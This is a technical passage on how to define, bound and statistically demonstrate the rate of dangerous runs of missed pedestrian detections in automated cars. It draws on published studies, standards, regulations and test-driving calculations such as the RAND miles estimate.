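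They also require the car to identify pedestrians at 50 metres, so that it can stop comfortably from 60 km/h. This distance is generous by their own figures, because a car that slows by 20 km/h per second stops from 60 km/h in three seconds and 25 metres. Without braking, it would travel 50 metres in those three seconds, so the extra 25 metres give it 1.5 seconds, or 45 frames, to react and to make up for missed detections.

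Gauerhof and colleagues could not test the one-in-five requirement because they lacked the software to follow objects through the frames. They measured a log-average miss rate of 29 percent for pedestrians taller than 50 pixels. This common benchmark averages the per-frame miss rate over several confidence thresholds. At some of those thresholds the detector may miss fewer than 20 percent of frames, but at any threshold where it misses 29 percent, it cannot meet a limit of one in five. Even with a miss rate below 20 percent, the requirement would hold only if the misses were spread out.

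Borg and colleagues adapted this requirement for SMIRK, the simulated emergency brake. In at least 99 percent of sequences of five images, taken at ten per second, the detector must miss a pedestrian within 80 metres in no more than one image. Their tests were looser and allowed two or more misses in up to 3 percent of sequences. On the verification data, 0.13 percent of sequences had two or more misses with the detector alone, and 2.3 percent did with the second network, which rejects images unlike the training data. Borg and colleagues report the requirement as met, but 2.3 percent meets only the test limit and is more than twice the 1 percent that the written requirement allows.

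Neither requirement limits how bad the worst sequences may be. In SMIRK's test, a sequence with five misses out of five counts the same as one with two. Both requirements are also expressed as shares of sequences, which do not translate directly into dangerous events per hour.

*Bayesian Test Design for Reliability Assessments of Safety-Relevant Environment Sensors* (Berk, Kroll and colleagues, 2017) uses the mean rate of safety-relevant perception errors, a measure much closer to the example claim. In its case study, a hypothetical sensor has to stay below 10⁻⁷ errors per hour, or one error in ten million hours. This limit is ten times stricter than the one in the example claim and covers more kinds of error: missed objects, phantom objects, large errors in position or speed, and wrong classifications. The analyst must decide which of these errors are relevant to safety for a given driving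 function.

Berk and colleagues point out that an error in a single measurement cycle usually has no effect, because functions such as adaptive cruise control react only to information that persists over several cycles. They therefore recommend counting errors that occur in several consecutive cycles, but they don't specify whether the minimum should be two, three or more.

### Hazardous misperception patterns

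Half a second without detections does no harm if the car is standing at a red light. Salay and colleagues therefore define dangerous errors together with the situation in which they occur. Their hazardous misperception pattern consists of a driving scenario and a set of perception error sequences. In the scenario, some behaviour of the car, such as failing to brake, would cause a crash. The set contains every sequence of errors that would make the car behave that way. A stretch of driving matches the pattern if it fits the scenario and contains at least one of these sequences.

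Salay and colleagues illustrate this with a car waiting at an intersection to turn left across oncoming traffic. The hazardous behaviour is starting the turn when an oncoming car is too close to stop. The detector may have missed the oncoming car, or the system may have misjudged its position or speed. They give no numbers for this example, but invented ones can show how an engineer would work out the pattern.

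Suppose the turn takes four seconds and the oncoming car travels at 50 km/h, covering 56 metres in that time. Missing the car does no harm if it is further away than that when the turn begins, but from 40 metres it arrives after 2.9 seconds, while the turning car is still in the oncoming lane. The planner will start this turn only if the tracker has no record of the oncoming car. If the tracker keeps a lost object for ten frames, the detector must have missed the car in all ten frames before the decision. The misses must also continue until the turning car can no longer stop short of the oncoming lane, which might take another ten frames. The pattern is then a run of 20 misses around the moment of decision. The same run a few seconds earlier would be harmless because the turning car would still be waiting. If the oncoming car has only just come round a bend, the tracker has no record of it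 yet, so the second ten misses are enough.

Salay and colleagues note that a faster oncoming car could make an even shorter run dangerous. The same crash can also happen if the detector reports the oncoming car in every frame but repeatedly puts it in slightly wrong places, because the system may then calculate too low a speed and start the turn. A count of misses would not include this case, so the engineers would have to define its error sequences separately.

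For the example car, the scenario is a pedestrian in the path of the moving car, close enough that the car may soon have to brake, and the error sequence is ten consecutive misses. The engineers would need further patterns for other scenarios, and could give each one its own share of the tolerable risk. Salay and colleagues suggest taking the scenarios from the vehicle's hazard analysis, which might use a list of pre-crash scenarios from the US road safety agency that accounts for 99.4 percent of reported light-vehicle crashes. But those crashes involved human drivers, and a neural network may fail in situations that give people no trouble.

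### Rules for deciding what is a miss

Two teams could apply the same detector to the same recordings and still report different numbers of runs of missed detections. Hoss (2023), in *Checklist to Transparently Define Test Oracles for TP, FP, and FN Objects*, lists the choices that can cause such differences and concludes that nobody can define misses fully objectively, because labelling always involves some judgement. Engineers can still write down their rules before counting, so that others can repeat the count.

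They first have to define the area in which a miss matters. Feifel, Franke and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection*, show how easily the most important people can drop out of a test. A popular benchmark uses only pedestrians who are at least 50 pixels tall and at least 65 percent visible according to their labelled boxes. In one of its images, these rules exclude a pedestrian standing directly in front of the car. Feifel and colleagues propose to start from the distance the car needs for emergency braking:

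distance = 6 m + v²/(2μg) + v × 0.4 s.

The six metres are a two-metre margin plus the distance from the car's rear axle to its front. The friction coefficient μ is 0.3, which suits a slippery road, and g is the acceleration due to gravity. At 30 km/h the formula gives 22 metres, with the last two terms rounded up. A pedestrian at that distance is about 190 pixels tall in the camera images used. For the example car at 50 km/h, the formula gives about 44 metres.

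The area also needs a width. Hoss warns that a pedestrian outside the chosen area may be running towards the road. In two seconds, someone running at 15 km/h covers about eight metres and a car at 50 km/h covers about 28. If the engineers count only people already in the lane, they will leave out a runner eight metres to the side who will be in front of the car two seconds later.

Engineers also need a rule for pedestrians who are hidden from view. A pedestrian who walks behind a parked van is hidden from the camera but may still appear in reference data recorded by a drone. Hoss argues that such frames could count as misses, because the system could have tracked the person through the gap, but also that the miss makes no difference if the planner already allows for someone behind any obstacle. Engineers who count runs must also decide whether hidden frames end a run. Suppose the detector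 misses a pedestrian in six frames, the van hides the person for five, and the detector then misses six more. If the hidden frames end the run, there are two runs of six, neither long enough to count as an event, but if the engineers skip the hidden frames and continue counting, there is one run of twelve.

The engineers must also decide how well a reported box has to fit the pedestrian. The usual measure, which SMIRK's tests also use, is the overlap score between the reported and labelled boxes. Cheng, Schuster and Burton (2021), in *Logically Sound Arguments for the Effectiveness of ML Safety Measures*, show that a box with a higher score can be more dangerous. A box that has the right height but leaves out the fifth of the pedestrian's width nearest the car's intended path scores 0.8, well above the usual threshold of 0.5. A planner that treats everything outside that box as free space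 may steer into the pedestrian. A box twice as wide and one and a half times as tall as the pedestrian, surrounding them completely, scores only 0.33, even though a planner that never enters it cannot hit them.

Cheng and colleagues therefore propose that a detection is safe only if the reported box completely contains the labelled one. To help a detector meet this criterion, they enlarge each box it reports by the largest factors needed in the training data. In their example, each box becomes 1.9 times as wide and 1.2 times as tall. When they checked their argument with a theorem prover, a program that verifies logical deductions, the argument failed until they added the claim that the labelled box contains the whole pedestrian.

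The example assumes a planner that keeps no distance from the box. A planner with a safety margin could cope with a box that is slightly too small, so the containment rule would count some harmless detections as misses. The rule also doesn't limit box size, so a box that covers the whole image would always pass. The engineers therefore need to set a limit or count false alarms separately. Even a perfectly placed box in the image doesn't give the pedestrian's distance, which the car also needs for braking.

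The time between labelled frames also affects the count. The tracking benchmark of nuScenes, a public driving dataset, scores two frames per second, while its cameras record 12 and its lidar 20. A half-second run of misses covers about one scored frame, so it looks the same as an isolated miss. To count runs, the engineers need reference positions for every frame, which can come from people, software or interpolation between labelled frames. Hoss also recommends timing each detection by when the driving software can use it. At 20 frames per second, a detection that arrives half a second late leaves the planner without information for as long as ten consecutive misses.

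### From the miss rate to the rate of runs

It is tempting to calculate the rate of runs from the per-frame miss rate, which engineers can measure with much less data. Suppose one pedestrian is always in view of the example car and the detector misses 5 percent of frames. An hour contains 72,000 frames. If every frame is independent of the others, a run of at least ten misses starts whenever a detection is followed by ten misses:

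72,000 × 0.95 × 0.05¹⁰ ≈ 7 × 10⁻⁹ per hour.

This is one run in about 150 million hours, so the detector would meet the bound of one per million hours by a factor of 150.

Now suppose that the detector still misses 5 percent of frames, but each miss is followed by another with probability 0.8. A run ends with probability 0.2 after each miss, so 72,000 × 0.05 × 0.2 = 720 runs end every hour, and in the long term the same number start. To reach a length of ten, a run must continue nine times:

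72,000 × 0.05 × 0.2 × 0.8⁹ ≈ 97 per hour.

The two results differ by a factor of about 14 billion, although the miss rate is the same. A real car does not always have a pedestrian in its path, but even with only ten three-second encounters per hour, the second detector would produce about 0.7 runs per hour, or 700,000 times the permitted rate. If the probability of another miss after a miss stayed below about 9 percent, the bound would hold even with a pedestrian always in view.

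Published test results show strong dependence between frames. Borg and colleagues report both single misses and sequences with two or more misses for pedestrians within 80 metres. From the single misses, one can calculate how many such sequences there would be if the frames were independent:

| SMIRK test | Share of pedestrian images missed | Five-image sequences with two or more misses | The same if frames were independent |
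|---|---|---|---|
| Internal data, detector alone | 0.17% | 0.21% | 0.003% |
| Internal data, with second network | 0.19% | 0.24% | 0.004% |
| Verification data, detector alone | 0.14% | 0.13% | 0.002% |
| Verification data, with second network | 1.95% | 2.3% | 0.37% |

For the detector alone, sequences with several misses were about 70 times as common as they would be if misses were independent. In every row, the share of such sequences is close to the share of missed images, which happens when nearly all misses come in groups.

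The last row also suggests why. On the verification data, the second network added 2,762 misses, and 2,546 of them involved adult men. The only adult man in that data was a simulated construction worker. The network evidently classified this figure as unlike its training data, and a pedestrian who looks unusual in one frame still looks unusual in the next. SMIRK's design even guarantees such runs, because once the second network rejects an object, that object stays rejected in all later frames.

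Salay and colleagues use a similar contrast to explain when errors might be independent from one frame to the next. In the left-turn example, rain may cause errors in the measured position of the oncoming car, and they consider it reasonable to treat these errors as independent. If the car's reflective body causes the errors, they continue in the next frame because the cause is still there. But rain can also produce runs of errors. Berk and colleagues list strong gusts of rain among the causes of dependent errors, along with poorly reflecting objects and low sun. A two-second gust would affect 40 consecutive frames of the example camera.

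Salay and colleagues nevertheless assume that misses are independent in their own case study, where a crash requires at least 14 misses in an approach of at most 55 frames. The detector missed the car ahead in 5.2 percent of ordinary scenes and 4.5 percent of crowded ones. They had 1,479 ordinary images but only 67 crowded ones, so the upper confidence limits on the miss rates were 6.7 and 11 percent. From these limits they calculated that at most about one approach in 10,000 would contain 14 misses. Nearly nine tenths of that figure came from the crowded scenes, mainly because there were so few images of them.

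They acknowledge that the calculation does not hold for unusual cars, because a detector that misses such a car once will probably keep missing it. If one stopped car in a thousand went undetected in every frame, those cars alone would produce ten times as many dangerous approaches as the calculated limit, but would raise the per-frame miss rate by only about a tenth of a percentage point.

Engineers can include dependence in the calculation if they measure it. Berk and colleagues write the rate of runs with at least j errors as

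λⱼ = λⱼ₋₁ × (probability of a further error after j − 1 errors in a row).

The starting value λ₁ is the rate at which runs of any length begin, 720 per hour in the second calculation above. Each further step multiplies the rate by the measured probability that a run continues. This formula is exact, but the last few probabilities have to come from long runs, which are the rarest.

If a few pedestrians are much harder to detect than the rest, engineers will underestimate how often long runs occur if they measure only how often a first miss leads to a second and assume that the probability stays the same after that. Suppose that in 99 percent of runs each miss is followed by another with probability 0.3, while in 1 percent of runs, perhaps those involving people in dark clothes at night, the probability is 0.98. Overall, 31 percent of first misses lead to a second. If the engineers use that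 figure for all nine steps, they expect one run in about 42,000 to reach ten misses. The true figure is one in about 120, nearly 350 times as many, and almost all of these runs come from the difficult 1 percent.

The engineers therefore have to count runs of ten directly or measure how the probability of another miss changes as a run grows. Direct counting needs more driving but requires no assumption about what happens within a run, because the whole run is a single event. During development, engineers can still use the probabilities measured from shorter runs to find a problem long before enough runs of ten have occurred.

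### Errors that a count of runs leaves out

Because the example claim covers only misses, the engineers need a separate limit on false positives. Feifel and colleagues argue that a second box on the same pedestrian matters less than a "ghost detection" in an empty part of the scene, and they count these two kinds of false positive separately.

Counting runs of misses also leaves out pedestrians whom the system detects in the wrong place. Under a matching rule that allows an error of two metres, a person in the lane can count as detected although the system places them on the pavement. The system may also get the position right but the speed wrong, and predict that someone stepping into the road will stand still. Hoss therefore notes that a system with no misses and no false positives could still cause accidents. These errors need their own patterns, with limits on their size and duration.

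Late first detections are harder to classify. If a child steps out from behind a van 15 metres in front of the example car, the car has time for only one missed frame, according to the table above. A detector that needs five frames to find the child would cause a crash without producing a run of ten missed frames. In SMIRK's internal test, 169 of the detector's 191 misses occurred where the pedestrian touched the edge of the image, usually because the person was entering or leaving the view. Such misses may be harmless if the person is still far from the road. To cover the dangerous ones, the engineers could count a second event, such as when a pedestrian appears within stopping distance and the detector has not reported them by the time the car must brake.

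### Driving models that output no list of objects

All the definitions so far require a perception component that reports objects. Hoss defines a miss as a real object that matches none of the reported ones. Some driving models of 2025 and 2026 work end to end, meaning one trained network turns camera images directly into a planned path or steering and braking commands. If a model reports no objects, every pedestrian is a miss by Hoss's definition and the count is useless.

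Developers can train an additional output that lists the objects the network has found, and then count runs of misses in that list. But the part of the network that plans the path may not use the list, so the model could brake for a pedestrian who is missing from it, or drive towards one who is on it. A low rate of runs in the additional output would support a safety claim only if the developers could also show that the planned path depends on the same information.

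The engineers could instead count what the vehicle does. The hazardous misperception pattern of Salay and colleagues is a useful starting point because its first part describes a driving scenario and a dangerous behaviour without mentioning the detector. For the example car, the engineers could replace ten consecutive misses with ten consecutive plans, made over half a second, that would all take the car into a pedestrian. They would still have to set the distance, the relevant area and the reference positions. Hoss similarly notes that existing measures that don't match objects still require someone to label the scene and decide which objects matter.

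This kind of count is harder to obtain from recordings. If the driver in the recording braked for the pedestrian, the model receives images from a car that is already slowing down, and its plans may look safer than they would have been on the road. To find out what the model would have done, the engineers have to let it drive, on a real road or in a simulator that responds to its commands. They also learn less from each failure, because a plan that leads into a pedestrian could result from a missed detection or from a wrong prediction of where the person will go.

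## Setting the highest tolerable rate

A run of misses hurts nobody by itself, so a limit on runs has to come from a limit on harm. The engineers of the example car must decide how many deaths or collisions per hour they would accept and what share of them may come from perception errors. They can then work out how many runs of ten misses would cause that share.

### From road deaths to a limit for perception

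The usual starting point is the record of human drivers. In *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving*, Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021) use German traffic in 2019, when 3,046 people died, or 4.0 per billion kilometres, which is one death per 250 million kilometres. They treat this distance as a lower bound, partly because some crashes kill several people, and take ten times the distance as an upper bound. Motorways had only 1.1 deaths per billion kilometres, so a car that drives only on motorways should be compared with that lower rate.

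Gottschalk and colleagues then assume that people will expect machines to fail 10 to 100 times less often than humans do. They acknowledge that they have no deeper ethical or scientific justification for these numbers. Even a hundredfold improvement would leave about 30 deaths a year in Germany, compared with about four from lightning. They allocate a tenth to a half of the acceptable risk to perception, because other parts of the vehicle can also cause deaths.

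| Step | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths in German traffic, 2019 | 4.0 per billion km | Measured |
| Average speed | 50 to 100 km/h | Assumed |
| Deaths per hour of driving | 2 × 10⁻⁷ to 4 × 10⁻⁷ | Calculated |
| Safety factor for machines | 10 to 100 | Chosen |
| Share of the risk for perception | 1/10 to 1/2 | Chosen |
| Tolerable deaths per hour from perception | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ to 2 × 10⁻⁸ | Calculated |

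The top of the final range is 100 times the bottom, and the two choices account for a factor of 50. Better accident statistics would therefore hardly narrow the range.

*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* sets a well-known target of 10⁻⁹ deaths per hour. It puts the human rate in the United States at 10⁻⁶ per hour and assumes that society will want machines to be a thousand times safer. In a footnote, it cites the fatality rate of airbags and aviation standards as the inspiration for this target, and gives 10⁻⁹ as the probability that an aircraft's wing will detach in mid-air. The thousandfold improvement is again a choice. The target applies to the whole vehicle, so perception would be allowed only part of that rate.

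Anyone setting a highest tolerable rate must state which kind of harm it covers. Gottschalk and colleagues note that injuries are roughly a hundred times as common as deaths, so a limit of 10⁻⁸ per hour is far stricter for injuries than for deaths.

### The risk budget

Salay and colleagues divide the tolerable risk among hazardous misperception patterns, each of which combines a driving scenario with the perception errors that would cause a crash in it. For each pattern, they calculate

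crash probability = P(crash | scenario and misperception) × P(misperception | scenario) × P(scenario).

The last factor is exposure, or how often the scenario occurs. The total risk is the sum of the risks from all patterns, plus a residual for crashes that fit none of them. The patterns must not overlap, or the sum would count some crashes twice.

Engineers can start from a tolerable total and give each pattern a share, or start from measured values and add them up. If one pattern is hard to improve, they can give it a larger share and take the difference from another. After retraining the network, they usually need to update only the misperception probabilities. Exposure changes only if the car adapts its driving to the detector's weaknesses, for example by avoiding busy roads.

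The residual is the weakest part of the budget. Salay and colleagues suggest basing it on the 0.6 percent of reported crashes that the US list of pre-crash scenarios leaves out, but that list describes the crashes of human drivers.

Their case study, in which a car approaches a stopped car, shows how the factors combine:

- **Crash, given the misperception: 1.** They assume that every approach with at least 14 misses ends in a crash.
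- **Misperception, given the scenario: 9.98 × 10⁻⁵.** This is the upper limit they calculated from the detector's per-frame miss rates.
- **Exposure: 0.0022.** They assume a stopped car at every intersection and an intersection every 500 metres. At 40 km/h the car travels 1.11 metres per lidar frame, so about one frame in 450 ends an approach.

The product, 2.20 × 10⁻⁷, is a probability per frame, not a rate per hour. At ten frames a second, an hour has 36,000 frames, so the bound is about 0.008 crashes per hour, or one in 126 hours. The assumptions are pessimistic, so the real car would probably crash much less often, but the bound is far too weak to show that the car is safe. Without the crowded scenes, which contribute most of the bound, it would still be one crash in about 1,100 hours. Salay and colleagues set no target in the case study and leave the residual open.

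Working backward from a crash limit to a miss rate shows how much depends on the assumption that misses are independent. Suppose this pattern is allowed to cause at most 10⁻⁸ crashes per hour. The car makes 80 approaches per hour, so at most about one approach in eight billion can contain 14 misses. If misses are independent, a detector that misses 2.6 percent of frames meets this limit, which seems achievable because it is half the miss rate that Salay and colleagues measured. But if one stopped car in a thousand goes undetected in every frame, those cars alone cause 0.08 crashes per hour, eight million times the limit.

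### From collisions to runs of misses

If the engineers count runs directly, the number of runs per hour already combines the exposure with the probability of misperception, so only one other factor remains:

tolerable runs per hour = tolerable collisions per hour / share of runs that end in a collision.

For the example car, suppose for illustration that the engineers tolerate 10⁻⁸ collisions per hour and that one run in a hundred ends in a collision. The limit is then 10⁻⁸ / 0.01 = 10⁻⁶ runs per hour, or one per million hours, as in the example claim. This calculation allots all of the tolerated collision rate to missed pedestrians. If the engineers allot only a tenth to them and leave the rest for missed cyclists, missed cars and other patterns, the limit falls to one run per ten million hours.

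The result changes in proportion to the share of runs that end in a collision:

| Share of runs that end in a collision | Tolerable rate of runs | Collisions per hour if the limit stays at one run per million hours |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 per 100,000 hours | 10⁻⁹ |
| 1 in 100 | 1 per million hours | 10⁻⁸ |
| 1 in 10 | 1 per 10 million hours | 10⁻⁷ |
| Every run | 1 per 100 million hours | 10⁻⁶ |

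One in a hundred may well be too optimistic. With the braking values used earlier, the car needs 13.8 metres to stop from 50 km/h, and it covers another 6.9 metres during ten missed frames. If the car has not yet begun to brake, a run that starts between about 14 and 21 metres from a standing pedestrian therefore causes a collision that braking could have prevented. If runs were equally likely to start at any distance between 14 and 60 metres, about 15 percent of them would end in a collision, and the engineers could tolerate only one run per 15 million hours. The share would be lower if the car had usually slowed down already or if pedestrians often left its path in time.

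Many runs also last longer than ten frames. In the earlier example of a pedestrian in dark clothes, each miss led to another with probability 0.98, so a run that has reached ten misses has an 82 percent chance of reaching twenty. The vehicle travels 13.9 metres during twenty misses, which would double the share of collisions to about 30 percent. The engineers should therefore record how long each run lasts and where it starts.

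Salay and colleagues suggest estimating this share by inserting misperceptions into randomly chosen simulated drives and counting the crashes. This is much easier than waiting for runs to occur, because every simulated drive contains one. If 300 such drives produced no crash, the engineers could state with 95 percent confidence that fewer than one run in a hundred ends in a collision. The inserted runs would need realistic lengths and distances from the pedestrian, because using only short, distant runs would make the share look too low.

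### Bounds from separate tests of the road and the detector

Vaicenavicius, Wiklund and colleagues (2020), in *Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis*, work through a simpler vehicle that drives along a straight, single-lane road and has to stop for stationary objects. They estimate two things separately: how many objects lie on the road, and how often the perception system overestimates the distance to an object so badly that the car does not brake. If there are fewer than 0.01 objects per kilometre and the perception system fails for fewer than one in a thousand, there are fewer than

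0.01 × 0.001 = 10⁻⁵ collisions per kilometre.

If the two estimates have chances α₁ and α₂ of being wrong, the chance that the combined bound is wrong is at most α₁ + α₂. For the example car, if the engineers demonstrate the rate of runs and the share of runs that end in a collision with 95 percent confidence each, they can in general state the bound on collisions with only 90 percent confidence.

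The method of Vaicenavicius and colleagues also deals with dependence between frames. The car hits an object only if perception fails in every frame in which braking could still prevent the collision. However dependent the failures are, the probability of failing in all of these frames cannot exceed the probability of failing in the frame where failure is least likely. They can therefore derive a valid bound from tests on single frames.

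However, the bound is too pessimistic to be useful for rare runs. If the example detector misses 5 percent of frames at every distance, the bound allows a run in 5 percent of encounters, or one every two hours at ten encounters per hour. To prove a limit of one run per million hours with this bound, the engineers would need a detector that misses fewer than one frame in ten million at some distance.

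Vaicenavicius and colleagues use the opposite assumption, that errors are independent, to show that a system is unsafe. An error in one frame usually makes errors in neighbouring frames more likely, so a system that fails to meet its safety target even under independence should be rejected. If the example detector's errors were independent, the probability that it misses in all ten frames of a given set would be about 10⁻¹³. The pessimistic bound of 5 percent is about 500 billion times higher, so tests on single frames cannot settle whether the detector is safe enough.

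The example is meant to teach the method and is not presented as realistic. At 50 km/h, 10⁻⁵ collisions per kilometre is one collision every 2,000 hours, or 50,000 times the rate tolerated for the example car.

### When the driving policy also fails

The share of risk that perception should be allotted depends on how well the rest of the vehicle works. *Modelling road hazards and the effect on AV safety of hazardous failures* (Popov, Buerkle and colleagues, 2022) presents a probabilistic model of motorway driving based on drone recordings of German motorways. It counts a hazard whenever a vehicle could be less than five seconds from a collision, allowing for some braking or acceleration by its neighbours. A new hazard began after an average of 18 seconds.

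In one version of the model, the perception system overlooks one hazard in 10,000 and the car handles all the others correctly. The probability of an accident within 9,100 hours, a little over a year of non-stop driving, is then almost 2 percent. In that time the car encounters about 1.8 million hazards and overlooks about 180. The model's inputs imply that roughly one overlooked hazard in 10,000 leads to an accident, so the expected number of accidents is about 0.02.

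Popov and colleagues conclude that perception failures can be much more common than accidents. In this version, the car overlooks a hazard about every 50 hours but has an accident only about every 450,000 hours. The gap depends on their assumption that one overlooked hazard in 10,000 leads to an accident, which they made because they had no suitable data. If one in a hundred did, as in the example claim, the car would have about two accidents in the same 9,100 hours.

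A small weakness in the car's response to recognized hazards has a much larger effect. If one correctly recognized hazard in a million leads to an accident, the probability of an accident within 9,100 hours rises above 80 percent. The effect is larger because the car has to respond correctly to all 1.8 million hazards, whereas perception failures cause accidents only through the 180 it overlooks.

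*Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* extends the model to intersections and to fast and slow driving, and again finds that failures of the driving policy dominate the risk. The probability of a serious accident within 9,100 hours is 0.1 percent when the policy is perfect and perception overlooks one hazard in a thousand, and 1.2 percent when perception is perfect and the policy has a failure rate of 10⁻⁵. These figures differ by a factor of 12, although the paper describes the difference as two orders of magnitude.

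The comparison also depends on the chosen inputs. One input is a probability per hazard and the other is a rate, so they can't be compared directly to show which system is better. The researchers could not measure how often hazards lead to accidents, so they tried a range of values. The model therefore doesn't establish that policy failures will cause most accidents in real cars, but it does show that a very strict limit on misses achieves little if the car often mishandles pedestrians it has detected.

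The conclusion here also depends on which harm is counted. The paper says that its figures compare unfavourably with human drivers, who travel several million kilometres between injuries and hundreds of millions between deaths. At the paper's assumed speed of 60 km/h, a 1.2 percent chance of a serious accident in 9,100 hours is one per 45 million kilometres, which is less often than human drivers have injuries but more often than they have deaths.

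### What standards and regulations require

ISO 21448, the standard for hazards that arise without a fault, requires a criterion for acceptable risk. Vaicenavicius and colleagues express this criterion as an upper limit ε on the expected harm per hour or kilometre. They take ε as given, so a manufacturer using their method must still justify the value it chooses.

The European Union's regulation on fully automated vehicles requires manufacturers to document that the driving system is free of unreasonable safety risks. This documentation supplements the regulation's performance requirements and tests.

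The United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) hosts the forum where many countries agree on vehicle regulations. The forum adopted its first rules for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). Manufacturers must present a safety case and operate a safety management system. The law firm Sidley writes in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) that the January draft did not prescribe a single performance figure. Meeting records on GlobalAutoRegs, a website about vehicle regulations, describe the drafts as relying more on the safety case and on monitoring vehicles in service than on strict pass/fail tests.

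The Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association's *Automated Driving Safety Evaluation Framework* (2026) requires an automated car to avoid collisions at least as well as a competent and careful human driver in all reasonably foreseeable situations. The numbers it gives are for test conditions, such as a road friction coefficient of at least 0.3. To assess perception, testers add disturbances such as rain or glare to a traffic scenario and check whether the whole vehicle still avoids a collision. Ten missed detections in a row are acceptable if another sensor or the tracker compensates for them. But if they cause a collision that a careful driver would have avoided, the car fails, however rare such runs are.

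## How many hours of driving support the claim

The engineers of the example car have chosen an event and a limit: fewer than one run of ten misses per million hours. To support the claim from driving alone, they record many hours, count the runs and work out which event rates the count makes implausible. If runs occur independently at a constant rate λ (lambda), their number in T hours follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of rare events:

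P(k events in T hours) = e^(−λT) × (λT)^k / k!

If events occur at a rate of λ per hour, the chance of seeing none in T hours is e^(−λT), which falls to 5 percent when λT = −ln 0.05 ≈ 3.0. After T hours without an event, the engineers can therefore state with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below 3.0/T. For a bound of one per million hours, they need 3.0 million event-free hours. A fleet of 1,000 cars, each driving eight hours a day, would take about a year to complete those hours and would cover 150 million kilometres at 50 km/h.

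If events do occur, the engineers look for the rate at which that many events or fewer would have a 5 percent chance:

| Events allowed | 95% upper bound | Hours needed for one per million | Time for 1,000 cars | Chance of passing if three times better than the limit | Chance of passing if ten times better |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/T | 3.0 million | 12 months | 37% | 74% |
| 1 | 4.7/T | 4.7 million | 19 months | 53% | 92% |
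| 2 | 6.3/T | 6.3 million | 26 months | 65% | 97% |
| 3 | 7.8/T | 7.8 million | 32 months | 74% | 99% |

The last two columns matter to the company that pays for the test. A detector exactly at the limit passes 5 percent of the time, as intended. A detector three times better than the limit produces one run, on average, in 3.0 million hours, so it fails the event-free test more often than it passes. To give it an 80 percent chance of passing, the engineers would have to allow four runs and drive 9.2 million hours, which would take the fleet more than three years. If they can run only the short test, they need a detector about ten times better than the limit, and they won't know beforehand whether theirs is that good.

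### When the assumptions fail

The calculation assumes a constant rate, independent events, a record of every event and a stopping rule the engineers fixed in advance. If any of these assumptions is false, a poor detector can pass far more often than 5 percent of the time.

The failure rate is constant only if the software is finished and the conditions don't change, as Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) point out in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*. Suppose a detector produces 0.2 runs of misses per million hours, and the engineers replace it for the last tenth of the test with a version that produces two. The chance of seeing no runs during the test is still 32 percent, although the car they will sell has twice the permitted rate. Zhao, Salako and colleagues suggest that a constant-rate model could still be defended for whole vehicles, because a simple safety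 subsystem may keep the overall failure rate steady while the learned parts change. That defence doesn't apply to runs of misses, because they come from a learned part.

Events may also come in groups. If a road worker in unusual clothing stands all day where dozens of the fleet's cars pass, several cars might miss the same person. If runs come in groups of five, a detector with one run per million hours produces only one group per five million hours, and has a 55 percent chance of going 3.0 million hours without an event. The engineers could apply the test to groups and multiply the bound by the average group size, but they would need 15 million event-free hours.

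If the engineers would notice only half of all runs of misses, a test in which they notice none supports a bound of 6.0/T instead of 3.0/T. These runs are easy to overlook because the detector's output contains no trace of the person it missed. Engineers can find some of them by checking what the car recorded afterwards. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, describe this approach for a monitor that allows or blocks a planned manoeuvre. Analysts use later recordings to decide whether the monitor was right, unless its intervention changed what happened next, in which case they have to work out what would have happened without it. For the example car, a person whom the detector misses at 30 metres but finds at 15 metres was almost certainly there all along, so software can trace that person back through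 the earlier frames. This does not work for someone the detector never finds.

The record should also state whether each error was a miss or a false alarm. Salako and Muhammad show that without this distinction, an assessor can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions even when trying to use the record cautiously.

The stopping rule is the easiest assumption to break with good intentions. Suppose the engineers plan for 3.0 million event-free hours, but one event occurs. They see in the table that one event is acceptable in 4.7 million hours, so they keep driving. A detector whose event rate is exactly at the limit now has two chances to pass, which raises its total probability of passing from 5 to 7.6 percent. If they are willing to continue to 6.3 and then 7.8 million hours, the probability rises to almost 11 percent. Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient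 quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, therefore rule out extending a test of this kind, so the engineers can choose any row of the table only before they start.

### Counting deaths instead of misses

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report for the US research organisation RAND, is the best-known use of this test. It examines how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they are as safe as human drivers. In 2013, 32,719 people died on US roads, or 1.09 per 100 million miles. Dividing 3.0 by that rate gives 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

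That is the minimum for a fleet that kills nobody. Kalra and Paddock also considered a fleet that does cause deaths, but 20 percent fewer than human drivers. The difference between the two rates is then small compared with the random variation in the count. To have an 80 percent chance of demonstrating the improvement with 95 percent confidence, the fleet needs

n = λ × ((1.645 + 0.842) / (λ₀ − λ))² miles.

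Here λ₀ is the human death rate per mile and λ is the fleet's rate, 20 percent lower. The number 1.645 comes from the confidence level and 0.842 from the chance of success. The result is about 11 billion miles, or roughly 500 years of driving for the fleet of 100. Leaving out 0.842 reduces the distance to 5 billion miles, but the fleet would then have only an even chance of success. With both numbers included, showing a 5 percent improvement would take 215 billion miles.

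Less severe harm is more common and therefore much easier to measure:

| What the fleet has to show, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No events, so its rate is at most the human rate | 275 million miles | 3.9 million miles | 1.6 million miles |
| Its own rate to within 20%, if equal to the human rate | 8.8 billion miles | 125 million miles | 51 million miles |
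| A rate 20% below the human rate, with an 80% chance of success | 11 billion miles | 161 million miles | 65 million miles |

Kalra and Paddock call even these distances optimistic, because the calculations assume that the human rate is known exactly. Many crashes go unreported, and the human rate, which was 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994, changes over time. Kalra and Paddock conclude that developers cannot establish safety before release by test driving alone.

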